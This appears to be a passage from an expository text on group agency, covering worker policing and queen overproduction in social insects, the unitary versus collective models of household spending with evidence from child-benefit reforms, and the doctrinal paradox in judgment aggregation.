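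*Killing and Replacing Queen-Laid Eggs* summarises the experiments that used this method, in which about 2 per cent of worker-laid eggs and about 50 per cent of queen-laid eggs survived. The handling seems to have caused most of the loss of queen-laid eggs, which would otherwise be a very serious mistake by the workers. When the researchers left queen-laid eggs where the queen had put them, workers removed 9.6 per cent of those in male cells over two days, and the queen refilled 85 per cent of the emptied cells, leaving a loss of between 1 and 2 per cent.

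Ratnieks also reports a comparison of 109 species of ants, bees and wasps that he and Tom Wenseleers published in 2006. Workers police each other's eggs in all 7 of the species studied where they are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, but in only 7 of 34 species where they are not. Workers' sons also make up a smaller share of males where workers are more closely related to the queen's sons, averaging 0.14 per cent in 15 such species, compared with 14 per cent in 75 species where workers are more closely related to each other's sons. These correlations persist after correcting for the tendency of closely related species to be alike.

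Relatedness cannot be the whole explanation, because workers in seven of those 34 species police one another without any gain in relatedness. Workers that lay eggs may do less work, which would give the rest of the colony a reason to stop them however closely related they are. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) argues that workers prevent one another from laying to make the colony more efficient, not purely because of relatedness. Cape honeybees also police one another's eggs, although relatedness gives them no reason to. The two explanations are compatible, and both predict policing in the ordinary honeybee.

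Policing also seems to discourage workers from laying eggs. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp and found that fewer workers lay eggs in species where policing kills a larger share of workers' eggs. All honeybee workers have ovaries, but at most one in a thousand lays eggs. Ten species are a small sample, and the correlation could have other causes, but we would expect this pattern if selection does not favour spending effort on eggs that other workers will eat.

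Although each worker in a honeybee colony would leave more copies of her genes by having sons, the colony behaves as if it had one goal because the workers police each other. The rest of a genome can suppress a selfish gene in much the same way. A queen can police a small nest by herself, but she could not watch a hive of up to 50,000 workers. A larger hive makes policing by workers easier because more of them can do it.

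### Bees that raise too many queens

In most social bees, a female larva can become a queen only if the workers give her the right food. In *Melipona*, a genus of stingless bees from tropical America, queens and workers grow up in the same kind of cell, and each larva's own development determines which she becomes. A colony needs a new queen only when it founds a daughter colony or when the old queen fails. Far more larvae develop into queens than the colony needs, and the workers kill the surplus.

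A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that a fraction z of the female larvae become queens and the rest become workers. The colony produces daughter colonies and males in proportion to its number of workers, and each daughter colony takes one of the available queens at random. The nest's queen mated once, as is usual in *Melipona*, so the larvae are full sisters with a relatedness of 0.75.

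If one more larva becomes a queen, her chance of heading a daughter colony is proportional to (1−z)/z, the number of workers per queen. She takes this chance from her sisters, who carry three-quarters of her genes, so the net gain is only a quarter of it. The colony also loses a worker, and with her some daughter colonies headed by sisters (weight 0.75) and some brothers (weight 0.25). These weights add up to 1. The gain and the loss balance when

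0.25(1−z)/z = 1,

which gives z = 0.2. One female in five should become a queen. If the larvae were genetically identical, the first term would be zero and there would be no surplus.

Ratnieks (2001), in *Heirs and spares*, predicted that between 14 and 20 per cent of females would become queens, with the higher figure for species in which the queen is the mother of all the males. He thought this agreed well with earlier studies, which had found an average of 22 per cent. Later counts were much lower, averaging 8.39 per cent in eight well-studied species and 9.65 per cent in a larger set of 21, according to *Toward greater realism in inclusive fitness models*.

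The newer paper attributes the difference to the colony's loss from surplus queens. It calculates this loss from how colonies grow, including how fast workers build brood cells and how soon they die, and finds that surplus queens reduce the number of daughter colonies about twice as much as Ratnieks had assumed. Doubling the loss in the calculation above lowers the result from 20 to 11 per cent. The full model predicts 9.97 per cent for the eight species. This matches the counts well, and the researchers took the model's inputs from colony growth, not from the number of queens. But the prediction's uncertainty range is about 5 to 13 per cent, so quite different counts would also have agreed with it.

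Another possibility was that the surplus queens benefited the workers. In a related species, some extra queens take over other colonies, so workers could spread their genes by raising them. *Tragedy of the commons in Melipona bees revisited* tested this idea in *Melipona beecheii*. Genetic markers revealed no queens that had taken over other colonies, and extra geraniol, a chemical that might have turned larvae into queens, had no effect. The results support the view that the larvae develop as queens in their own interest. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2004), in *Tragedy of the commons in Melipona bees*, compare this to people overusing a shared resource.

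*Melipona* bee colonies produce far more queens than the few spares a biologist would predict by treating the colony as an agent trying to found as many daughter colonies as possible. To predict the number correctly, the biologist has to treat the larvae as agents. According to Wilson, Okasha uses *Melipona* to illustrate how a group can fail the test of unity of purpose. The failure is narrow, because the workers' foraging and nest-building can still serve the colony.

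### The fire ant and its gene

Some conflicts in a colony depend on a single gene. In fire ants, workers with one copy of each *Gp-9* variant kill queens that have two copies of one variant. Queens with two copies of the other variant do not survive anyway, so the remaining queens have one copy of each, like the workers.

Biologists call a gene of this kind a green beard. It gives its carriers a recognisable trait and makes them treat other animals according to whether they have the trait. Dawkins explained the idea with an imaginary gene for a green beard.

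Wilson still treats the worker as the agent, because he thinks we should move from the organism to the gene only when we have to. One way to decide whether the agent is the worker or the gene is to check which of her genes benefit from her choice of victim. Suppose two queens are equally related to the worker, but only one has the favoured *Gp-9* variant. A gene on a different chromosome is equally likely to have a copy in either queen, so it gains nothing from the worker's choice between them. The favoured variant does gain if she kills the queen without it, because only the other queen can pass it on.

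If the worker's goal were her own inclusive fitness, counted over all of her genes, we would expect her to attack queens that were distant relatives or poor layers rather than choose by *Gp-9*. Treating the colony as the agent does not help either, because its need for eggs does not explain why workers spare queens of one genotype. Treating the worker as the agent still works well for predicting how she will find and attack a queen.

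### When a group can be said to maximise its fitness

The examples of the honeybee, *Melipona* and the fire ant suggest that a colony resembles an agent to the extent that its members cannot gain at one another's expense. Gardner and Grafen expressed this idea mathematically in *Capturing the superorganism* (2009), and concluded that a group can be treated as an agent maximising its own fitness only if selection within the group is absent or negligible.

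They start from an equation by the geneticist George Price, which splits the effect of selection on a gene's frequency into two parts:

change = cov(group's success, gene's frequency in the group) + average of cov(member's success, gene's frequency in the member).

"Cov" stands for covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together. Success is the expected number of offspring relative to the population average. The first part is positive if groups with more copies of the gene leave more offspring than other groups. The second part is positive if carriers leave more offspring than other members of their own group.

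An invented example with two groups of four animals shows why the second part matters. Each animal would have two offspring on its own. An animal with a "helping" gene has one fewer but adds three offspring to the group, spread evenly over all four members. Group A has three helpers and group B has one, so half the animals are helpers at the start.

Each member of group A gains 2.25 offspring from the helping. The helpers have 3.25 each and the fourth animal has 4.25, a total of 14. In group B the helper has 1.75 and the others have 2.75 each, a total of 10. The group with more helpers does better, but only 11.5 of the two groups' 24 offspring inherit the gene. In Price's equation, selection between the groups adds 4.2 percentage points to the gene's frequency and selection within them takes away 6.3. Helping therefore declines, although someone who looked only at the success of the groups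 would predict that it spreads.

The prediction becomes correct if the differences within groups disappear. This happens if the members of each group share its offspring equally, or if the animals are sorted into groups of clones, with all four helpers in group A.

| | Offspring of group A | Offspring of group B | Helpers among the offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed groups, members compete | 14 | 10 | 48% |
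| Mixed groups, members share equally | 14 | 10 | 54% |
| Groups of clones | 16 | 8 | 67% |

Gardner and Grafen made the comparison precise with six links between selection and the choices of an ideal agent. For example, if every group is doing as well as it can, no gene should change in frequency. If some groups do better than others, each gene's frequency should change according to the gene's association with group success. And if no gene is spreading and no new gene could spread, every group should be doing as well as it can.

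All six links hold for groups of clones, and none holds when members can differ genetically and compete. Four hold when members differ genetically but something completely represses competition between them. The other two fail because a better way of organising the group may require several new genes in different members. A mutant that arises alone may not meet the right partners, so a population can get stuck even though all its groups could do better. Groups of clones avoid this problem because one mutation changes every member at once.

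No real species has zero selection within groups. Gardner and Grafen still think it is useful to treat a colony as a single agent where such selection hardly affects the traits of interest, just as biologists treat animals as agents although some genes occasionally spread at the expense of the rest of the genome. Honeybees are one of their examples, because policing represses almost all competition within the colony. They add that workers can be in conflict with the queen even if they are sterile. When a queen has mated once, a worker's relatedness is 0.75 to her sisters and 0.25 to her brothers, while the queen's is 0.5 to both her daughters and her sons. Workers can therefore gain by raising more females than is best for the queen.

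They also deny that policing is an adaptation of the colony. A trait can evolve for the good of the group only once selection within the group has stopped, and policing is one of the things that stops it. So policing must first have evolved because it benefited the workers who did it, which seems possible given the relatedness figures. This argument is convincing about how policing began, but selection on the colony as a whole could still improve policing once it is in place.

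Okasha and Cédric Paternotte also examine the result in *Group adaptation, formal darwinism and contextual analysis*. They distinguish two ways of understanding the links and argue that the two have different implications for when a group counts as adapted.

### Colonies with a single queen

Gardner and Grafen's model treats the members of a group as interchangeable, which poorly describes a queen and her workers. In *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, Twyman and Gardner (2026) instead modelled colonies with one queen and workers that cannot breed. In their model, all six links hold whether a colony's traits depend on the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both.

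The workers need to be related to the queen, but only slightly, because their genes can reach the next generation only through her. If they were unrelated to her, their genes could improve the colony without any copies being passed on, and selection could not act on them. That slight relatedness is enough helps explain why queens in many species evolved to mate with several males after their workers had lost the chance to found colonies. Mating with more males lowers relatedness among the workers, but the colony benefits if the extra sperm lets the queen produce a larger workforce.

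Twyman and Gardner's model also gives reason to think that the partial result for groups with repressed competition may be too pessimistic. Gardner and Grafen had introduced single mutants, whereas Twyman and Gardner assume that a whole group with a better design can enter the population at once, for instance by migrating from elsewhere. They suggest that this assumption could restore the two missing links, so how many links hold depends partly on how a new design is assumed to arrive.

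Few real colonies meet the conditions. According to Twyman and Gardner, biologists have found complete control of reproduction by one queen only in some stingless bees and some ants. If workers lay eggs or several queens breed, selection acts within the colony again and all six links fail. Even the honeybee fails, because about one male in a thousand is a worker's son. But the links are exact statements, and a violation this small will rarely lead to a wrong prediction about how a colony forages or builds.

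The model also leaves out sex differences and takes the division into queens and workers as given, so it does not cover a *Melipona* larva that could become either. Twyman and Gardner warn that conflict over the ratio of males to females can considerably harm a colony, even in traits that the queen and workers do not disagree about.

### A fleet herd or a herd of fleet deer

A group of clones has no internal conflict of interest, but Gardner and Okasha disagree about whether this makes its traits adaptations of the group. Okasha relies on an old distinction between a fleet herd of deer and a herd of fleet deer. A deer runs fast because speed saves that deer from wolves. The herd is fast as a result, but speed did not evolve to help the herd. Okasha argues that this is true even if the deer are clones, and that a trait with no social function belongs to the individual and should not be called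 an adaptation of the group.

Gardner replies that Okasha misdescribes his position, which is that we may think of every trait of a clonal group as an adaptation of the group, not that we must. He accepts describing the deer's speed as an adaptation of either each deer or the herd, as he does with the white blood cell, because the best speed is the same for both. He wants to know when a biologist can safely treat the group as an agent for all of its traits, and is not trying to sort the traits one at a time.

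Gardner is right about the best value of the trait, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions if conditions change. A deer living alone would still benefit from running fast, but it would gain nothing from an alarm call that warns others. Biologists can use Okasha's distinction to predict which traits will remain useful when the group breaks up. The distinction matters for explaining why a trait evolved, but not for working out how fast the deer should run. It also applies to identical copies of an AI model, which can do the same thing without working together.

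In *Beyond society* (2009), David Queller and Joan Strassmann place groups on two separate scales, one for how much the parts cooperate and one for how much they conflict. They reserve the word "organism" for units with a lot of cooperation and very little conflict. The clonal herd has no conflict but little cooperation, so it would not qualify. A honeybee colony has high cooperation and low conflict. *Melipona* colonies also cooperate a great deal, but they have a serious conflict over who becomes a queen.

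Separating conflict from cooperation makes it easier to see what unity of purpose requires. Gardner and Grafen's result concerns conflict and shows when a group's success correctly predicts how its traits will evolve. Okasha's objection concerns cooperation, since the members of a group may have no conflict and still do nothing together. Wilson reports that Okasha accepts groups as agents only when they resemble superorganisms, and these groups have little conflict and a lot of cooperation.

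### Ants choosing a nest

Even without conflict, a group might not choose consistently. A coherent group trades off its goals stably enough that its actions do not undo one another. *Temnothorax* ants are convenient for testing this because they live in small cavities and the whole colony moves when its nest is damaged. They prefer a dark cavity with a narrow entrance, but when choosing between nests they often have to trade one feature off against the other.

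Suppose that nest A is darker and nest B has the narrower entrance. Now add a third nest, as dark as A but with a wider entrance than A's. A consistent chooser would ignore it because it is worse than A. But such decoys tend to make people and many animals more likely to choose the option the decoy resembles, which here is A. If a colony did this, we could not say how much it valued darkness relative to a narrow entrance, because the answer would depend on which other nests were on offer.

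Susan Edwards and Stephen Pratt (2009) gave colonies choices of this kind and found that decoys did not change their preferences. Takao Sasaki and Pratt (2011) then compared whole colonies with ants choosing alone. Decoys changed the preferences of the single ants but not those of the colonies.

The likely reason that decoys affect colonies less than single ants is that few ants in a colony ever compare nests. Most scouts visit only one site, and the better it is, the sooner they begin to lead others there. The colony settles on the site that gathers ants fastest, so there are few comparisons for a decoy to distort. In this respect, treating the colony as having a stable preference gives better predictions than treating a single ant that way. The experiments cover only nest choice, and the ants have little reason to want different nests.

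## Couples: does a household spend as one agent?

Economists have a detailed theory of how one person chooses what to buy, but much of their data comes from households. They have usually applied the theory to households as if a couple were one person. This approach, called the unitary model, gives the household a single utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and assumes that the household buys whichever affordable option has the highest number. Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2010) note in *The Economics of the Family* that the model can be criticized as not entirely faithful to a basic principle of economics, that individuals and not groups make decisions.

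Couples are a useful test of Okasha's condition. Unlike bees, spouses can talk and make agreements, so they have a better chance than most groups of settling on one goal. The theory also makes exact predictions about what a household with one goal would buy.

### What a single utility function implies

If a couple has one utility function, its spending depends on prices and its total income, not on which partner receives the income. Economists call this income pooling. If couples pool income, moving a government benefit from fathers to mothers without changing the amount should not change what families buy.

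The other prediction concerns prices. When chocolate becomes dearer, a household faces a new price and is also poorer. To separate the two effects, economists imagine giving the household just enough extra money to afford what it bought before. With this compensation, a one-penny rise in the price of chocolate should change purchases of beer by the same number of units as a one-penny rise in the price of beer changes purchases of chocolate. This is called Slutsky symmetry. For any two goods i and j,

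∂qᵢ/∂pⱼ + qⱼ ∂qᵢ/∂x = ∂qⱼ/∂pᵢ + qᵢ ∂qⱼ/∂x,

where q is the quantity bought, p is the price and x is total spending. The second term on each side is the effect of the compensation.

This rule follows from the least money a household would need to stay as satisfied as it is now. If the household buys 50 bars of chocolate, an extra penny on each bar raises that sum by 50 pence. The quantity of each good is therefore the slope of this minimum cost with respect to the good's price. The order in which we take two derivatives makes no difference, so the quantity of beer must change with the price of chocolate at the same rate as the quantity of chocolate changes with the price of beer. The argument needs a single level of satisfaction to hold fixed, and two people with different wants may not have one.

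### Becker's altruist

The economist Gary Becker gave a reason why a family might pool its income even if its members want different things. He supposed that one member cares about the others and is rich enough to give them money.

Suppose a husband's income is £80, including a £10 government benefit, and his wife's is £20. He wants them to have equal amounts to spend, so he gives her £30 and each has £50. If the government pays the benefit to her instead, he gives her £20, and each still has £50.

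The wife can be completely selfish. Suppose she could gain £4 by doing something that costs her husband £10. Their total income would fall from £100 to £94, he would even things out as before, and she would end up with £47 instead of £50. So she does best by making the family's total as large as possible. Becker called this the rotten kid theorem, because a selfish child of an altruistic parent has the same reason to behave well. According to Browning and colleagues, he introduced it explicitly to justify income pooling. Much like policing in a beehive, the altruist's gifts remove the gain from acting against the whole.

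The theorem holds only if the altruist is giving money both before and after any change in incomes. If the wife earns £60 and the husband £40, he would like £10 of hers but cannot take it, so a further shift of income between them changes what each can spend. The husband must also decide on his gift after his wife has acted. Otherwise she could take the money and then do the thing that costs him £10.

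Money must also be able to make up for everything the selfish member cares about. Suppose the wife earns £20 and her husband earns £80, and he evens out their money but takes no account of her free time. If she works less, she earns £10 and gains free time worth £7 to her. Each then has £45 instead of £50, so she works less because the free time is worth more to her than the £5 she loses. Both would have preferred an agreement in which she kept working as before and got £53 while he got £47.

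### Two utility functions and a weight

The main rival to the unitary model is the collective model, which the economist Pierre-André Chiappori developed in 1988 and 1992. It gives each partner a utility function and makes no assumption about how they settle their differences, except that the result is Pareto efficient. In other words, nothing else they could afford would make one of them better off without making the other worse off. Under standard assumptions about preferences, such a couple chooses as if it were maximising

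μu₁ + (1−μ)u₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are the partners' utilities. The weight μ lies between 0 and 1 and measures the first partner's influence. It can depend on prices, on total income and on who earns what. If it never changed, the whole expression would be a single utility function, and the couple would behave just as the unitary model predicts.

Suppose Anna cares only about chocolate, Ben cares only about beer, and they have £100 to spend. Let Anna's utility be the logarithm of the amount of chocolate and Ben's the logarithm of the amount of beer, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before. The couple maximises

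μ ln(chocolate) + (1−μ) ln(beer).

This total is highest when an extra pound would add the same amount to it whether the couple spent it on chocolate or beer. An extra pound on chocolate adds μ divided by the spending on chocolate, and an extra pound on beer adds 1−μ divided by the spending on beer. These amounts are equal when the couple spends 100μ pounds on chocolate and the rest on beer.

Suppose μ is 0.6 when Anna earns £75 of the £100, and 0.5 when each of them earns £50. If their earnings change from the first split to the second, spending on chocolate falls from £60 to £50. Prices and total income stay the same, so the couple could have afforded either combination both times. If they were maximising a single fixed utility function that ranked one combination higher, they would have chosen that combination both times. If it ranked the two equally, it would give them no reason to switch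 when their earnings changed. Yet both choices are efficient, because any other way of spending the £100 would leave one of them with less of the only thing he or she wants.

A weight that depends on prices can also break symmetry, but only when there are at least three goods, because with two goods symmetry follows from the budget. Suppose Ben divides his spending equally between beer and crisps, μ is 0.5, and every good costs £1 a unit. The couple buys 50 units of chocolate, 25 of beer and 25 of crisps. If beer goes up by a penny, they need 25 pence in compensation. Half of that goes on chocolate, so they buy 0.125 more units of it. If chocolate goes up by a penny, they need 50 pence. A quarter of that goes on beer, so they buy 0.125 more units of beer. The two increases are equal, as the unitary model predicts.

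But a higher beer price might also weaken Ben's bargaining position, because he would be worse off living alone. If it raises μ from 0.5 to 0.501, the couple buys another 0.1 units of chocolate, for a total increase of 0.225. If the price of chocolate doesn't affect μ, a rise in that price still increases beer purchases by only 0.125, so symmetry fails.

In the collective model, symmetry can fail only through the single number μ. Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, derived from this a condition weaker than symmetry that efficient couples must satisfy. A couple's compensated price responses must equal a symmetric set of responses plus a correction, in which each entry is the effect of μ on demand for one good multiplied by the effect of one price on μ. Data can violate this condition only if they cover at least five goods.

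The same reasoning applies to any factor that affects the partners' influence but not their tastes or budget, such as divorce law. Suppose a shift in earnings towards Anna raises spending on chocolate by £10 and lowers spending on beer and crisps by £5 each. If a new divorce law raises spending on chocolate by £4, then under the model it must lower spending on beer and crisps by £2 each. A different pattern would count against the model. With only one such factor and no variation in prices, household purchases alone cannot refute the model, because there is no second set of changes to compare with the first.

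### Price responses of single people and couples

Symmetry often fails in data on household spending, but this alone is weak evidence against the unitary model, because researchers may have used the wrong equations or grouped the goods badly. To address this, Browning and Chiappori used Canadian data to fit the same flexible type of demand equations to single women, single men and couples without children. The data did not reject symmetry for single women or single men. For couples, the data rejected symmetry very strongly but did not reject the weaker condition.

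The comparison with single people makes the study persuasive, because poor equations should have made them fail the test too. But a test can miss a violation when prices vary little or the sample is small, so passing does not prove that each single person has a stable utility function, or that the collective model is correct for couples.

Browning and colleagues report that a later study by Kapan reached similar results in Turkey, where high inflation caused large changes in relative prices that were mostly outside the households' control. Traditional rural households were an exception, because their spending was consistent with a single utility function. A household in which one person always decides would also pass this test, so the result does not show that the members of those households wanted the same things. Kapan also found that children over 16 influenced decisions, so describing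 some households may require more than two utility functions.

### The child benefit that moved to mothers

The obvious test of income pooling is to compare couples in which the wife has more of the income with couples in which she has less. A well-known study of Brazil by Duncan Thomas found that children were healthier when the mother received a larger share of the family's unearned income. But as Browning and colleagues point out, women who plan further ahead may save more, which gives them more unearned income, and may also spend more on their children. The correlation could then arise even in households with a single utility function.

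A change in British policy avoided this problem. Before April 1977 the government supported families with children through tax allowances and a taxable payment, and in practice the money went to the higher earner, usually the father. The government then replaced these with a tax-free child benefit paid directly to the mother, worth about 8 per cent of male earnings for a family with two children. Couples had not chosen the change, so differences in their characters could not explain its effects.

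Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales (1997) used the Family Expenditure Survey, an official survey of household spending, to compare families before and after the reform. They looked at clothing because the survey recorded men's, women's and children's clothes separately. Spending on women's and children's clothes rose significantly relative to spending on men's clothes. Income pooling predicts no such change if total income stays the same. But the reform raised some families' incomes considerably, and a richer family might divide its clothing budget differently even if it has only one goal.

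All families with children received the new benefit, so the study had no unaffected families with children to compare them with. Hotchkiss (2005), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, looked at couples without children and found that their spending on women's clothes had also risen relative to men's. The reform did not affect these couples, so something else, such as fashion or prices, may have caused the increase in both groups. Hotchkiss considered several explanations and concluded that none could rule out either bargaining or income pooling.

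Ward-Batts (2008) replied with data on individual households rather than the grouped data used in earlier studies. Browning and colleagues find the reply convincing, partly because the timing in Hotchkiss's comparison was inconsistent. Ward-Batts also looked at spending on things other than clothing. According to the summary in *British Tax Credit Simplification, the Intra-household Distribution of Income and Family Consumption* (Fisher, 2014), families spent a larger share of their income on toys, pocket money, restaurants and takeaways, and a smaller share on cigars, pipe tobacco and snuff. A change in women's fashion is unlikely to explain all of these changes.

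When South Africa's government extended old-age pensions to a large part of the black population, some children lived with a grandmother who received one and others with a grandfather who did. Esther Duflo (2003) found that a grandmother's pension greatly improved the health of girls in the household, while the same amount paid to a grandfather had no significant effect.

Browning and colleagues suspect that journals are reluctant to publish studies that find no effect of who receives the money, so the evidence against pooling probably looks more unanimous than it is. They still consider it overwhelming. Browning and Chiappori helped create the collective model and are not neutral judges, but the results from Britain and South Africa do not depend on that model being right.

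### Later tests

In 2003 Britain again moved money between parents. Until then, a tax credit for low-income working families had usually arrived with the main earner's wages. The government replaced it with two credits and paid the part for children to whichever parent the couple named as the main carer. The total amounts and the rules on who qualified changed little. Fisher compared low-income couples with middle-income couples, whom the reform was less likely to affect, so that a general change in spending would show up in both groups.

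He found no effect on broad categories of spending, but he did find changes within them. Families spent more on toys and musical instruments and less on gambling. The strongest effects were on things the whole family used, as families spent more on the home and less on holidays. These effects were modest, but they are evidence against income pooling in a rich country a generation after the child benefit reform. They don't show that children gained overall, since children benefit from spending on holidays too.

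In July 2016, a Canadian reform more than doubled the child benefits that households received, which are paid to mothers. Manzur and Pendakur, in *How did the Canada Child Benefit affect household bargaining?*, estimate that the reform raised women's share of the couple's consumption among homeowners but not among renters. They find little sign that either partner's preferences changed. This fits two stable utility functions and a moving weight, though the model does not predict that only homeowners' weights would move. The study is a less direct test of pooling than the British reforms, because families received more money overall and the researchers started from the collective model.

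The weight may also change gradually over decades. *Gender inequality in expenditure Great Britain 1978 to 2019* (2025) uses spending on men's and women's clothes to estimate what fraction of adult spending women consume. A change in that fraction would not show that any particular couple had changed its goal, because the couples of 2019 were mostly different people from those of 1978, and tastes may have changed too.

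### How far the goal moves

The unitary model is a good approximation for some purposes. In one Canadian study that Browning and colleagues describe, raising the wife's share of earnings from 25 to 75 per cent increased her share of the couple's spending by only 2.3 percentage points. Someone predicting how much couples will spend on food could reasonably ignore a shift that small.

It matters more for predicting how much each partner will work. Chiappori, Fortin and Lacroix (2002) studied childless American couples in which both partners worked. They found that wives worked less and husbands worked more in states where divorce law was more favourable to women. The law had no significant effect on how much single people worked. A one-point difference on a four-point index of divorce law corresponded to a transfer of about $4,300 a year from husband to wife. A larger proportion of men in the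 local population had a similar effect, and both factors changed the partners' working hours in the fixed proportions that the collective model requires.

Studies of taxation in several European countries, also described by Browning and colleagues, found that the unitary model tends to overestimate how much men change their working hours after a reform and underestimate how much women do. For a significant fraction of households, a reform made both partners better off according to the collective model but reduced the household's utility according to the unitary model. An official who treated those couples as single agents would therefore have opposed a change that both partners wanted.

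Unequal influence does not by itself cause these errors. In a Danish survey, couples reported whom each purchase was for, and in about half of households one partner received about twice as much as the other, or more. A wife who always gets a third of the spending may have good reason to complain, but her household can still have a single goal, which changes only when her share of influence changes.

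As with male sterility in plants, treating the parts as the agents gives better predictions. The collective model uses two fixed goals and one changing weight to explain why the change favours the partner whose income rose, and why divorce law should have the same kind of effect. We could keep a single goal by adding the partners' earnings to the household's utility function, so that the couple likes beer more when Ben earns more. This would fit Anna and Ben's purchases only after we had seen them, and it wouldn't explain either the direction of the change or the effect of divorce law.

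Some couples cooperate less efficiently than the collective model assumes. Christopher Udry (1996) found that households did not organise their production efficiently, and Fisher thinks the British results fit a model in which partners decide separately how much to contribute to things they share. But even a couple that cooperates efficiently may not have a single fixed goal. Efficiency requires only that the partners leave no mutual gain unused, given the weight each partner's preferences carry now, and those weights may change.

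Suppose a couple buys a piano for £600 while Anna earns more. A year later, when Ben earns more, they sell it for £400. Each decision can be efficient at the time, but together they cost £200 for one year with a piano, and both partners might have preferred either to keep it or never to buy it. They could avoid such reversals by agreeing at the start how much weight to give each partner's preferences, and keeping to that whatever each later earned. According to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, groups that choose consistently under risk must also use fixed weights.

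## Courts and committees: when members' votes do not form one view

Spouses can fail to act as one agent because they want different things, but a court can fail to form a single view even when all its members want the same thing. Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant must pay damages for breach of contract, and each wants only to apply the law correctly. The defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. The judges have heard the same evidence but interpret it differently.

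| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent. Judge 2, for example, finds a contract but no breach, and so rejects liability. Yet most of the judges think there was a contract, most think there was a breach, and most think the defendant is not liable. This can happen because each majority is made up of a different group of judges.

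The defendant wins if the court votes only on the verdict, but loses if it votes on the two premises and derives the verdict from them. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this problem, which lawyers call the doctrinal paradox.

### Why other voting rules fail too

The philosophers List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. They considered any rule that takes the members' judgments on a list of connected propositions and produces judgments for the group. Each member's judgments are complete (for every proposition on the list, the member accepts either it or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the member also accepts anything on the list that follows from what he or she accepts). The group's judgments should have the same three properties. List and Pettit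 then add three conditions on the rule:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of such members' judgments.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which judgments, so if two judges swapped opinions the result would stay the same.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

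No rule can satisfy all of these conditions if the group has at least two members and the list includes two independent propositions, their conjunction, and the negation of that conjunction.

The example of the three judges shows why. Two judges accept "there was a contract", two accept "there was a breach", and two accept "there was not both a contract and a breach". Under anonymity and systematicity, the group must treat propositions with equal numbers of supporters alike, so it accepts all three statements or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that there was both a contract and a breach. It must then accept that there was a contract, which is one of the three statements it did not accept.

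A larger odd-numbered group has the same problem if the extra members come in pairs with opposite opinions. In an even-numbered group, half the members can accept the conjunction and the other half can accept its negation, so the group must accept both or neither. The theorem resembles Kenneth Arrow's better-known theorem about combining people's preferences.

A shared purpose may be necessary for treating a group as an agent, but this case shows that it is not sufficient. The judges share a purpose by any reasonable standard, yet the court may still have no consistent view to act on. They are like the heater and cooler that are both set to 20 degrees but have thermometers that give different readings. The contradiction would disappear if better evidence brought the judges to the same opinion about the contract and the breach.

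### Procedures that keep a group consistent

In *Group agency*, List and Pettit (2011) nevertheless argue that some groups are agents in their own right. They think a group can be an agent if its procedures keep its judgments consistent.

A simpler system makes the reason for requiring consistency clearer. Pettit describes a robot that sets fallen bottles upright. To handle bottles of different sizes in different places, it has to register where each bottle is and adjust its movements. If it registered a bottle as both standing and fallen, it would have no basis for deciding whether to reach for it. A court that finds a contract and a breach but no liability leaves lower courts in a similar position.

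The court can solve this problem by voting on the premises and deriving the verdict from the results. This breaks systematicity, because the court no longer decides the verdict in the same way as the premises. The court also sometimes overrules most of its judges, as in the example, where it finds the defendant liable although two of the three disagree.

A group can even make a decision that all of its members oppose. In another of List and Pettit's examples, the employees who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss of pay. One worker doubts that the guard would work, another doubts that the danger is serious, and the third cannot bear the loss, so all three oppose giving up the pay rise. But each premise gets two votes out of three, so if they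 vote on the premises, the group is committed to giving it up.

Other procedures have different drawbacks. The members can give one person or a board of directors the authority to settle contradictions, which breaks anonymity. They can also require more than a simple majority. For three connected questions, a threshold of more than two-thirds, or seven votes on a bench of nine judges, rules out contradictions. A consistent judge can accept at most two of the statements "there was a contract", "there was a breach" and "the defendant is not liable". Nine judges can therefore cast at most 18 votes for the three statements, and the bench would need 21 to accept them all. But under this rule the bench would often reach no decision.

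Contract law specifies which questions are the premises, but many groups have no such guide. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending, and must decide in September whether to cut other spending. Suppose the party refuses to borrow, can afford either measure alone but needs cuts elsewhere to afford both, and has three equal factions. The first wants both measures and accepts the cuts. The second wants only lower taxes, the third wants only more defence spending, and both oppose cuts elsewhere.

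If the party keeps its earlier promises, it must cut other spending in September, even though two-thirds of its members object. If it had voted on other spending in June, it would have protected that spending and then been unable to raise the defence budget. An observer who knew what every member wanted would still need to know the order of the votes to predict the party's programme.

Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, rejects List and Pettit's inference from such results that group agency is more than the agency of individuals, and questions the assumption that every form of agency must be rational. This dispute makes little difference to prediction. Anyone who knows the court's procedure and the judges' opinions on the premises can work out the verdict without supposing that the court has a mind of its own, though knowing only which verdict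 each judge favors is not enough.

### Judges who care only about the verdict

Voting on premises gives a less reliable result if judges misreport their opinions. Suppose judge 2 cares only about the verdict and wants the defendant to win. If everyone votes honestly, the court finds the defendant liable. If judge 2 instead votes that there was no valid contract, only judge 1 accepts the contract, and the defendant wins. Judge 3 could also change the verdict by voting that there was no breach. If judge 1 wants the defendant to lose, the judges' interests conflict, and the procedure lets one of them gain by misreporting.

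Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, call a voting rule manipulable if a member who disagrees with the group about some proposition could bring the group into agreement by submitting judgments they do not hold. A rule avoids this exactly when it has two properties. The group's judgment on each proposition must depend only on members' judgments about that proposition, and an extra vote for a proposition must never cause the group to reject it. Voting on premises lacks the first property, because the verdict depends on the votes about the contract and the breach.

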